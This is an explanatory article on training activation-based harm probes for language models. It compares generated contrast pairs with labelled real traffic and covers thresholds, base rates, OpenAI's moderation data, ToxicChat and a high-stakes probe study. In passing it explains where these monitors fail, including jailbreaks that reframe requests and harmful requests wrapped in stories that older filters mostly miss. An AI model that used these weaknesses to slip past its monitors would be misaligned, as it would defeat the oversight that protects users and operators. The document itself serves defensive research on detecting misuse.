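# Training data for harm probes: synthetic contrast sets and labelled user traffic compared

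## How a harm probe is trained, labelled and scored

A harm probe is a small classifier that flags harmful use of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Its input is the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes while processing a conversation, whereas an ordinary text filter takes the words themselves. The probe uses these activations to score a request, a reply or a whole conversation. A high score can block the answer or trigger further review of the conversation.

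Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users get around the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or reframe the request. A second language model could check every conversation, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can double the running cost. A probe adds very little to the cost because it uses activations that the model already computes to answer. Google now runs such probes on public versions of Gemini.

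A probe learns about harm only from its training examples. A developer can have another model write these examples, usually as harmful and harmless versions of the same text, or can label real conversations. The choice determines who decides what counts as harmful and how much of the data is harmful, and both affect the finished probe.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes one activation per token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. Each activation is a list of 8,192 numbers. Some properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in the space of possible activations, so texts with such a property lie further along its direction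 than texts without it.

A linear probe looks for one such direction. It consists of a weight vector w, as long as the activation, and a single number b, the bias. For an activation x the probe computes

z = w·x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability of harm. z is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), so z = 0 corresponds to p = 0.5 and z = 2.2 to about p = 0.9. A conversation has many tokens, so the probe also needs a pooling rule to combine the token scores into one score for the conversation. The simplest rule is the mean, and the choice of rule matters a good deal for very long inputs.

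Training means finding values of w and b that fit the labels. Write y = 1 for a harmful example and y = 0 for a harmless one. The usual penalty for one example is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A harmful example has a loss of 0.105 if p = 0.9 and 2.303 if p = 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised most. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts w and b to lower the total loss, while the language model stays frozen. This procedure is called logistic regression. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that running a mean-pooled probe takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 140 billion for running Llama-3.3-70B as a separate judge.

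An even simpler method makes it easier to see what a probe picks up. To detect breaches of written rules, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*) averaged the activations of rule-abiding texts, subtracted the average for rule-breaking texts, and scored each new text by how far it lay along the resulting direction. Ten labelled pairs per domain were enough to determine the direction. Anything that differs on average between the two sets of texts affects it, whether or not the difference relates to the rule. Cross-entropy training weights features better but has the same weakness. It can use any feature that predicts the label in the training set, including shortcuts, which separate the classes in one dataset but mean nothing outside it. A probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained to detect high-stakes situations flagged a text about someone who had gone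 through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery. When they deleted the word "emergency", the probe no longer flagged the text.

### Writing examples to order

A contrast pair is meant to keep a probe from relying on features that merely accompany harm. It consists of two examples that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. In an invented pair, the harmful version is "Write a message to my grandmother that gets her to tell me her bank PIN," and the harmless version is "Write a message to my grandmother that reminds her never to tell anyone her bank PIN." The recipient, subject, format and most of the words are the same. A probe that responds only to grandmothers or bank PINs can't tell the two apart, because both versions mention them.

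Contrast sets are older than harm probes. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked the makers of ten language datasets to edit their own test examples slightly, so that the correct answer changed. Models that did well on the original tests did worse on the edited ones, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues used the edited sets only for testing, because a model trained on edits made in the same way could learn new simple rules from them. For example, if the harmless text in each of a thousand pairs like the PIN pair contains "reminds" or "never", a probe can get a perfect score by detecting warnings.

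Gardner and colleagues also doubted that anyone could automate the work, because a program that could push an example across the boundary would usually need to be able to do the task already. Large language models are now close enough to that ability for developers to try automating it. The result is a synthetic contrast set, a training set of generated harmful and harmless examples that reflects where the generating model draws the boundary between the two.

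How much a pair holds constant depends on the instructions used to generate it. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write two situations of similar length in the same domain with the same kinds of people, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. GPT-4o then wrote one message for each situation in a prescribed tone, language and format, and was told to keep the two messages as similar as possible. In one of the resulting pairs, a coastal community asks how to gather evidence against a chemical plant that dumps waste, and a teacher asks how to revive her pupils' interest in composting. The messages match in tone and format but not in subject, so a probe could do quite well on this pair by learning to detect the topic of pollution. A classifier that only counted words was 88.9% accurate on the training data, helped by words such as "crisis" and "minor". McKenzie and colleagues removed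 the samples with the most misleading words, but they acknowledge that some cues remained.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) uses a much stricter kind of pair in several test sets, in which the same user prompt has one harmful reply and one harmless reply. Because the prompt is the same, a probe that relies on topic can only score at chance.

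Probes can score much lower when the harmful and harmless texts are closely matched than when they are loosely matched. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes five probes that separated harmful from harmless text almost perfectly on a broad contrast, with AUROC between 0.996 and 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). On 70 closely matched pairs, the same probes scored between 0.701 and 0.860. At the thresholds in use, each flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless texts. The study does not establish the cause, but a probe that partly tracks subject matter would produce this pattern.

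Hard negatives are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, such as a student's question about how hackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. A matched negative, such as the PIN warning above, is a hard negative made from a particular harmful example by removing or replacing only the harmful part.

### Labelling a real conversation

Real conversations don't come in matched harmful and harmless versions, as the examples in a synthetic contrast set do. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to tidy up a birthday message to a former colleague, talks about the weather for a while, and then asks, with two typos, how to find out where she lives now. The company samples this conversation from its logs, removes names and other personal details, and gives the text to a labeller with a written definition of harm. The labeller can't tell from the conversation whether the user wants to send a card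 or stalk her, but might label it "harmless". The company then adds the conversation to the training set, including the typos and small talk, with a label that may be wrong.

User traffic resembles the text the probe will see in use, but little of it is harmful. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a developer has to label about half a million randomly sampled conversations to find 500 harmful ones. Developers therefore often mix their sources. For Gemini's probes, Kramár and colleagues used random coding and chat traffic, with personal details removed, as harmless examples, and took their attack examples from security experts and from generated dialogues.

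### Where the labels come from

The easiest way to label generated text is to take the label from the prompt. The developer asks for a harmful example and marks whatever comes back as harmful. Sometimes the generator doesn't follow the prompt, and the label is wrong. A subtler problem is that when the label is chosen before the text is written, the wording tends to reveal it. Sadhu and colleagues examined seven public benchmarks for rule compliance and found that a word-counting model with no access to the rules could solve four of them. In one of the four, each case ended with a statement of the outcome, such as a fine. Deleting that statement lowered their probe's average AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the story also revealed the label. Human experts had labelled another of the four, so good labels don't prevent this problem. For test data, Checkervarty kept the prompt's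 label only where two language models agreed with it, and checked 30–40% of those samples by hand.

A language model can also act as a judge and label existing text. McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each example from 1 to 10, then discarded examples with middling ratings and those where GPT-4o expressed low confidence. Typically, the problem with this method is that the probe may learn the judge's idiosyncratic reading of "high-stakes". If the same judge also labels the test data, as it did in this study, the test won't detect this error. Dropping the ambiguous cases also makes the test easier. McKenzie and colleagues raised the concern about relying on one judge themselves and annotated 20 samples from each test set by hand. The human raters agreed with one another on 78% of samples and with GPT-4o on 87%, which is reassuring about GPT-4o's labels but less so about how clearly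 "high-stakes" is defined. On a set of prompts that often depended on cultural background, agreement fell to 58% between raters and 75% with GPT-4o.

Crowdworkers, who label or write examples for small payments, have habits and gaps in knowledge that affect the data. In a well-known dataset of sentence pairs that Gardner and colleagues cite, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence follows logically from the other, because of how the annotators happened to write. Gardner and colleagues also thought it was hard to convey fine distinctions to workers without expertise, and many harm labels depend on such distinctions.

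Domain experts are better at recognising attacks, but their time is expensive and they make mistakes too. Security experts labelled the short attacks and the hard negatives for the Gemini probes, and Kramár and colleagues still suspect that labelling errors explain some of their poor results. Experts can also judge something other than what the probe's user wants to detect. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) audited two standard jailbreak benchmarks by hand and found that the labels did not reliably track actionable harm. They therefore count a caught example as a detected attack prompt, not as a prevented harmful answer.

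### Thresholds and AUROC

A probe flags every input that scores above a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the probe flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a probe's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of harmful inputs caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. For example, if four harmful examples score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful example scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. With these scores,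 a threshold of 0.5 gives a false-positive rate of 25% and a false-negative rate of 25%.

Suppose the probe is then used on a service where people write differently, and every score moves halfway towards 1. The harmless examples now score 0.85, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55. The order of the eight examples hasn't changed, so AUROC is still 0.81, but the old threshold of 0.5 now flags all eight. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to check whether a threshold will still work on a new service.

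A probe's false-positive rate can rise sharply when a threshold chosen on one set of harmless examples is applied to another. To get a false-positive rate of 5%, developers usually score a set of harmless examples and set the threshold so that 5% of them score above it. Tehabsim and colleagues did this for a linear probe on Llama-2, using curated instructions as the harmless set, but the same threshold flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users. For a related detector that uses gradients instead of activations, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports a threshold that flagged 8.74% of harmless synthetic conversations and 90.85% of harmless real ones. A threshold of 0.5 is not a natural default either. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, the best single threshold across held-out datasets was 0.01.

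Even when the data stays the same, a probe with a high AUROC can have a poor catch rate at the thresholds an operator would use, because AUROC averages over false-positive rates that no operator would accept. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 on its test sets but caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.957 that caught 64% at a threshold certified for 5% false positives.

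### When harm is rare

Whether 1% is a low false-positive rate depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. If 1,000 of one million conversations (0.1%) are harmful, a probe that catches 90% of harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate correctly flags 900. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. Of the 10,890 flags, 8.3% are correct.

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, 98.9% of the same probe's flags would be correct. In the million conversations, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct. If it rose by the factor that Tehabsim and colleagues measured, from 1% to about 4%, only about 2% of flags would be correct. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they chose their threshold.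 An operator who uses the probe only to decide which conversations a stronger classifier should examine can tolerate many more false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues consider rates of 20–40% reasonable for that purpose.

Training sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. King and Zeng (2001) give a good statistical reason for this in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. They studied wars, which are about as rare as harmful prompts, using 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. The rare cases provide nearly all the information, so a researcher can collect all of them, add a modest random sample of the others, and lose little. The fitted weights remain sound, and only the bias term needs correcting.

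The correction follows from Bayes' theorem, which splits the odds of harm into two factors:

P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)] × [P(harmful) / P(harmless)]

The first factor on the right measures how much more typical the activation x is of harmful text than of harmless text. The second is the odds of harm before anyone looks at x. In a balanced training set these odds are 1, and their logarithm is 0. In traffic with 0.1% harm they are 0.001/0.999, and their logarithm is about −6.9. The corrected log-odds are therefore

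z_corrected = z + ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ z − 6.9

After correction, a score of 0.9 from the balanced probe becomes a probability of harm of about 0.9%. A conversation needs an uncorrected score of 0.999 to have a 50% probability of harm after correction.

The correction shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of the conversations or the AUROC. With two classes, it is equivalent to moving the threshold, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes. It doesn't fix scores that were already wrong. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, for medical classifiers, that an error in the log-odds stays the same size after the correction. King and Zeng describe an alternative, which is to weight the training examples so that the classes count in their true proportions. Here, each harmful example would get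 a weight of 0.002 and each harmless one 1.998. Weighting can do better than the correction when the sample is large and the model has the wrong form.

The correction assumes that P(x | harmful) and P(x | harmless) are the same in training and in use, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) writes as an equation. The proportions of the two classes may change, but the distribution of inputs within each class must stay the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and distinguishes it from changes in the inputs themselves, which the correction does not address.

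In King and Zeng's example of how the assumption fails, a researcher compares liver-cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The patients also sought medical care, found the right specialist and had the right tests, and a model will confuse these traits with the disease. Similarly, a probe trained on generated attacks and real harmless traffic can partly learn to tell generated text from real text. King and Zeng suggest, as one remedy, drawing the healthy group from people who took the same liver test and turned out not to have cancer. Hard negatives are meant to make the two groups comparable in the same way. A synthetic contrast set avoids the mismatch because one model writes both halves, but neither half necessarily resembles what users type. Both halves of labelled user traffic do, as long as the service, its users and their jailbreaks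 haven't changed since the sample was taken.

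## Labelled user conversations: OpenAI's moderation data and ToxicChat

The most detailed accounts of training on real user traffic describe text classifiers rather than probes. OpenAI's moderation filter dates from 2022 and the ToxicChat dataset from 2023, before most work on harm probes. Training a probe on traffic requires the same decisions about which conversations to label, who should label them, and what to do when almost none are harmful.

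### How OpenAI found rare cases

OpenAI's filter scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It also has separate scores for the worst forms of three of these: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built the filter by fine-tuning a small GPT model. In the paper's sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017%, or about one in 6,000, contained hateful threats.

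OpenAI got around this with active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the examples that people label next. It drew a large random sample of production text, masked personal details and scored everything with its latest filter. For labelling, it then picked some texts at random, some that had scored above a threshold for one of the categories, and some that had scored close to 0.5, where the filter was least certain. Finally, it reweighted the selection using the samples' metadata to make it more diverse.

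To measure the benefit of active learning, Markov and colleagues ran the same training procedure twice, once with active learning and once with random selection. Each run started with 6,000 labelled public examples and had three rounds of training. In each round they scored 500,000 production texts, chose about 2,000 to label and added them to the training set. About 40% of the actively chosen texts were harmful in some way, against 3.4% of the random ones. The share with self-harm content rose from 0.09% to 1.85%, or from two examples per batch of 2,000 to 37. Hateful threats rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, or from less than one example per batch to about 13. The filter improved more with active learning in every category, and in rare categories the gain was up to tenfold.

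Rarity also makes it hard to check the labels. If 0.09% of texts involve self-harm, an annotator who marks everything as safe is right 99.91% of the time. For each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore checked ten texts that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the filter had scored above 0.5, rather than relying on overall accuracy. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They then listed the texts whose labels differed from the model's predictions and audited a sample. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled the whole list. Regular meetings about disputed cases led to more precise instructions.

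### What generated text added

OpenAI used synthetic data mainly where user traffic supplied few useful examples. Before it had a working filter, it needed examples of self-harm and graphic violence, which public datasets mostly lacked, so it had GPT-3 write them. In one prompt, OpenAI requested a forum post about self-harm that contained some writing errors and the word "camera" but not the phrase "self-harm". Excluding the phrase stops a classifier from simply learning to detect it. For categories that stayed rare after several rounds of active learning, OpenAI gave the generator real harmful examples to imitate. People labelled the output in both cases.

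A third use comes close to a synthetic contrast set. Early versions of the filter gave a high hate score to the bare phrase "black women." Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them either with a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as a blanket, which made it safe. Neither the insult nor the name of the group predicts the label by itself. They measured the effect with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision (the share of flags that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of harmful examples caught). Unlike AUROC, AUPRC drops when false alarms far outnumber a few true cases. Adding 69,000 of these curated examples raised AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551.

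Generated text without human labels did worse. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained, labelled each one according to the prompt or the examples in it, and found that the filter's performance fell. They suspect that wrong labels caused the drop. Earlier studies had reported gains from this method, but mostly when researchers started with only a handful of real labels.

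Markov and colleagues also compared three training sets by testing on production traffic. The first had about 90,000 public examples, the second added the 69,000 synthetic ones, and the third added 60,000 labelled production texts to the public and synthetic examples.

| AUPRC on production traffic | Public data | Public + synthetic | Public + synthetic + production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
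| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Production text improved performance more than the synthetic examples did in every category except sexual content involving minors, and for graphic violence the synthetic examples made performance worse. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the synthetic examples targeted particular weaknesses of the filter, while the production texts came from the same traffic as the test. No model was trained on public and production data alone, so we can't tell from the table whether the synthetic examples still helped once real labels were available.

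Part of the problem with the public data was its style. Production texts were usually much longer, while many of the public hate examples were tweets, and the filter learned to give high hate scores to text containing "#". To counter such shortcuts, Markov and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled production texts to train the filter so that its internal features for public and production text became hard to tell apart. This raised AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281 when all the labelled data was public. When the training set already included labelled production data, self-harm AUPRC rose only from 0.621 to 0.632, and hate AUPRC fell slightly.

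### ToxicChat

OpenAI did not release its production data. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a public dataset, *ToxicChat*, from a random sample of real prompts sent to the online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation, dropped non-English and very short prompts, and masked personal details.

Four of the researchers labelled the prompts. On a trial set of 720 prompts, they agreed 96.11% of the time and found 7.22% to be toxic, which includes offensive, sexist and hateful content. Two people who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree on about 87% of prompts, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. For the main set, two annotators read each prompt that went to human review, and the group discussed every disagreement. The researchers then used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts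 they had missed. The finished dataset has 10,166 prompts, of which 7.10% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaks.

Existing filters missed most of the toxic prompts. Perspective, a widely used filter trained on online comments, caught 2.7% of them at its recommended threshold. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 11.7%, although 84.3% of its flags were correct. Lin and colleagues then trained the same small language model, RoBERTa, on several datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The table shows F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

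| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| ToxiGen (text generated by GPT-3) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5% | 80.0% |
| RealToxicPrompts (web text) | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 37.7% |
| ConvAbuse (earlier conversational agents) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6% | 32.3% |
| Six outside datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7% | 5.1% |
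| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 83.5% |

The model trained on generated text caught nearly as many jailbreaks as the one trained on ToxicChat, but four out of five of its flags were wrong. Combining six outside datasets gave a lower F1 than using ConvAbuse alone. Adding the chatbot's reply to the user's prompt raised F1 only from 72.1% to 72.6%.

Some of ToxicChat's lead comes from how Lin and colleagues set up the test. They split the prompts at random, so the same people labelled both halves to the same standard, and both came from the same two weeks. If several users had copied the same jailbreak from the internet, it could easily have ended up in both halves.

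OpenAI's low score is more surprising, because its filter was trained on real traffic. But that traffic came from a different service and an earlier period, and OpenAI has no separate category for jailbreaks. The threshold probably matters too. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the filter on prompts pooled from nine datasets, including ToxicChat. The filter caught only 7.4% of malicious prompts but had an AUROC of 0.905, so it ranked prompts much better than its catch rate suggests.

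The same test also gives some reason to doubt that a classifier needs traffic from the service it will guard. Zizzo and colleagues trained DeBERTa, another small language model, on a broad mix of public attack and harmless datasets that did not include ToxicChat. It caught 91% of the malicious prompts in the pooled test, with a precision of 53%. But they don't break these scores down by dataset, and several of the other malicious sets in the test consist of well-known jailbreaks that may resemble those in the training data.

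### When an old filter chooses the data

Developers often look for harmful examples among conversations that an existing filter has flagged, because a much larger share of them are harmful. A classifier trained on these examples may miss the same kinds of harm as the old filter. Suppose a service has 1,000 harmful conversations, half of which ask for something dangerous outright while the other half wrap the request in a story. The old filter flags 80% of the direct requests and 10% of the stories, so the labellers see 400 direct requests and 50 stories. Stories then make up 11% of the labelled harm instead of 50%. If the company also treats unflagged traffic as harmless, the other 450 stories enter the training set with the wrong label. Nine harmful stories are then labelled harmless for every one labelled correctly, and the new classifier learns to let them through.

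Bayes' theorem gives the general form:

P(x | harmful, flagged) = P(x | harmful) × P(flagged | x, harmful) / P(flagged | harmful)

The middle factor on the right distorts the harmful class and breaks the assumption behind the base-rate correction, so that correction can't remove the distortion. Weighting each example by the inverse of its chance of being flagged would work in principle, but not for attacks that the old filter never flags, because there are no examples of them to weight.

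ToxicChat has a mild form of this problem. To save work, Lin and colleagues used Perspective to score the first 7,599 prompts and marked the 4,668 that fell below a low cut-off of about 0.04 as non-toxic without human review. In the trial, this cut-off missed only one of 48 toxic prompts, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 11% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). They also left the automatically labelled prompts out of the evaluation, so a classifier's score would not drop if it had learned Perspective's mistakes on them.

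OpenAI's random sample is a partial remedy, because a text can enter it whatever score the old filter gives it. It works for common harms but is very inefficient for rare ones. If a new attack makes up 0.01% of traffic and the filter confidently scores it as safe, annotators would have to label about 100,000 random texts to find ten examples. Picking texts with scores near 0.5 doesn't help with an attack that scores near zero. The audits can also miss such an attack, since they only cover texts that an annotator or the filter considered harmful.

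A probe can also learn a filter's classifications directly, when the filter supplies its labels. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used an older RoBERTa classifier to score a language model's responses to toxic comments. It labelled every response scoring 0.5 or more as toxic and trained linear probes on the language model's averaged activations.

### Real conversations in recent probe research

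A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no activation probe trained mainly on labelled conversations from ToxicChat, WildChat or LMSYS-Chat. The last two are large public collections of real chatbot conversations. Researchers use such data mostly for testing. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation set with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations as negatives, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses WildChat to set thresholds.

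The closest case is *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), which tests probes trained on WildGuardMix, a public moderation dataset, on ToxicChat and OpenAI's public moderation examples. The probes flagged requests for bikini wallpapers and for a love story in which the girl dies, which count as false positives because ToxicChat labels both as harmless. *Beyond Linear Probes* attributes such errors to a notion of harm specific to the training dataset. An operator with stricter rules might still want these requests flagged.

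A single method's scores can also vary a good deal between datasets. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak, 84% on AEGIS 2.0 and 83% on BeaverTails, all publicly available safety datasets.

The evidence for training on labelled traffic comes mostly from text classifiers. The selection problem also applies to probes, since it arises before any model is trained. The gains may differ in size, because OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on its labels, whereas a linear probe fits a few thousand weights to fixed activations.

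### Who may train on conversations

Real conversations contain private information, which limits who can label them. Lin and colleagues labelled the ToxicChat prompts themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers because the masking might have missed some personal details. They could publish the prompts because users of the Vicuna demo had been told that their conversations were collected and might be distributed under an open licence. Markov and colleagues could not share their production test set for privacy and legal reasons, so outsiders cannot rerun their comparison of training sets.

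Contracts with business customers restrict training further. Under Anthropic's *commercial terms*, the company may not train models on customer content, although its *Service Specific Terms* allow it under an optional "Development Partner Mode". In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of prompts and replies for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. The reason it gives in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is that some attacks only become visible across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the company promised not to use the data for purposes unrelated to safety, including training its models. That wording leaves some doubt about whether Anthropic may use the data to train safety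 classifiers.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened as a public beta in November 2026, reportedly closes this gap. Customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, and automated systems scan them for misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not use the information to train models or classifiers, and Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) attributes the same commitment to the company's announcement. Anthropic's pages confirm only part of this. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company's September announcement of the system, states that Anthropic has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will, but it doesn't mention classifiers. *API and data retention*, part of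 Anthropic's documentation, likewise rules out "model training" without the customer's express permission.

The system also withholds prompts and replies from Anthropic, which receives metadata instead, Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer's security team reviews flagged transcripts and tells Anthropic what it found. Anthropic can therefore learn that a flag was wrong but cannot add the conversation to a training set. OpenAI is running an early trial of a stricter arrangement, "private inference", which would hide prompts and replies from OpenAI even while its models process them, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

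Consumer chats are easier to obtain. Anthropic trains on them by default unless users opt out, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas in its summary of the *Anthropic Privacy Policy*. A probe trained on such chats may have to monitor business traffic that looks quite different. The exceptions to the privacy rules also skew the available data towards conversations that a filter has already caught. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic may still use an opted-out user's chats if they are flagged for safety review. Anthropic deletes business conversations covered by the 30-day rule at the end of that period, except those that its automated systems have flagged or the law requires it to keep. After that, most attacks that the filter missed are no longer available.

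## Synthetic pairs tested on real conversations: the high-stakes study of 2025

Developers who can't train on their users' conversations can generate training examples instead, but the resulting probe still has to work on real text. In a study of high-stakes interactions presented at NeurIPS 2025, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six public datasets, most of them containing text by real people, and measured how much a few labelled examples from the same datasets helped.

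### High stakes and harm

McKenzie and colleagues define an interaction as high-stakes if the context indicates that the model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. Medical and investment advice are typical cases. A patient asking about a drug dose and a coastal community seeking evidence against a polluter are both in high-stakes situations, but neither is misusing the model. An operator who used a high-stakes probe to detect misuse would flag many innocent people. McKenzie and colleagues instead want to send flagged conversations to further monitors.

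The difference also affects how much we can learn from the study about training data for harm probes. Subject matter is a useful clue to stakes, since a chemical spill usually matters more than a compost bin. It is a much worse clue to harm, because a student and an attacker can ask about the same data breach. Training on pairs that differ in subject can therefore produce a decent stakes probe even if the same approach would produce a poor harm probe.

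### Generating and checking the pairs

When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes messages directly, it conveyed the stakes through a few telling words, so they had it invent a pair of situations first and then write the messages. Each request for a situation combined one of more than 40 topics, from pets to espionage, with a type of user and a reason why something might be at stake, such as permanent harm or financial loss. The messages came in four tones and four lengths, from about 20 to 200 words. About 61% were in English and the rest in Hindi, German and French.

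Few of the 8,000 messages look like chatbot traffic. The set included 1,377 messages formatted as prompts to a language model and 1,518 questions. The other 64% were third-person statements, responses to a situation or lines from a character's perspective.

Both messages in a pair also had the same target length, so that length would not reveal the label. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one language, length, tone or format at a time and tested them on the others. None of these factors had a significant effect on accuracy. However, the check did not cover topic, and GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test text for this check.

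One pair from the dataset illustrates why topic matters. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reproduces a high-stakes message that asks for help assessing whether a dam will fail and adds that lives are at stake. Its low-stakes partner asks which features a new park should have. Bajwa and Poesio describe the pairs as sharing a situation but not the wording, though these two messages seem to describe different situations.

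Some word cues also remained in GPT-4o's synthetic messages. But when McKenzie and colleagues trained a word-counting classifier on those messages and tested it on the external datasets, it did far worse than their probe, so the probe must have learned something beyond the messages' vocabulary.

### Six pooling rules

All the main probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which McKenzie and colleagues chose by cross-validation on the synthetic data. The probes differed in how they combined token scores. Suppose that a three-token text has the scores 0, 4 and 0:

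| Pooling rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all scores | 1.33 |
| Maximum | Highest score | 4 |
| Last token | Score of the final token | 0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over any window (here 2 tokens, in the study 40) | 2 |
| Softmax | Weighted average in which higher scores get more weight | 2.11 |
| Attention | Weighted average with separately learned weights | Depends on the weights |

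The softmax rule gives token t, with score s_t, the weight

weight_t = e^(s_t/φ) / Σ e^(s_j/φ)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. The constant φ was 5 in the study. A very large φ gives the mean and a very small one gives the maximum. An attention probe replaces s_t/φ in the weights with q·x_t, where x_t is the token's activation and q is a second learned vector. It can therefore learn that a word matters without also treating it as a sign of high stakes.

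Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that stakes usually depend on the whole conversation, which the other three rules partly ignore. Attention's extra flexibility can also cause errors. In one example, the word "jammer" got a high score for stakes, but the probe put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes", and so classified the text as low-stakes.

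### Results on the six datasets

GPT-4o labelled the test data, and McKenzie and colleagues balanced each set so that half of its examples were high-stakes.

| Test set | Contents | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations between people and a chatbot, often with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| ToolACE | Generated conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 804 |
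| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 604 | 785 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts in several languages, meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 | 23 |

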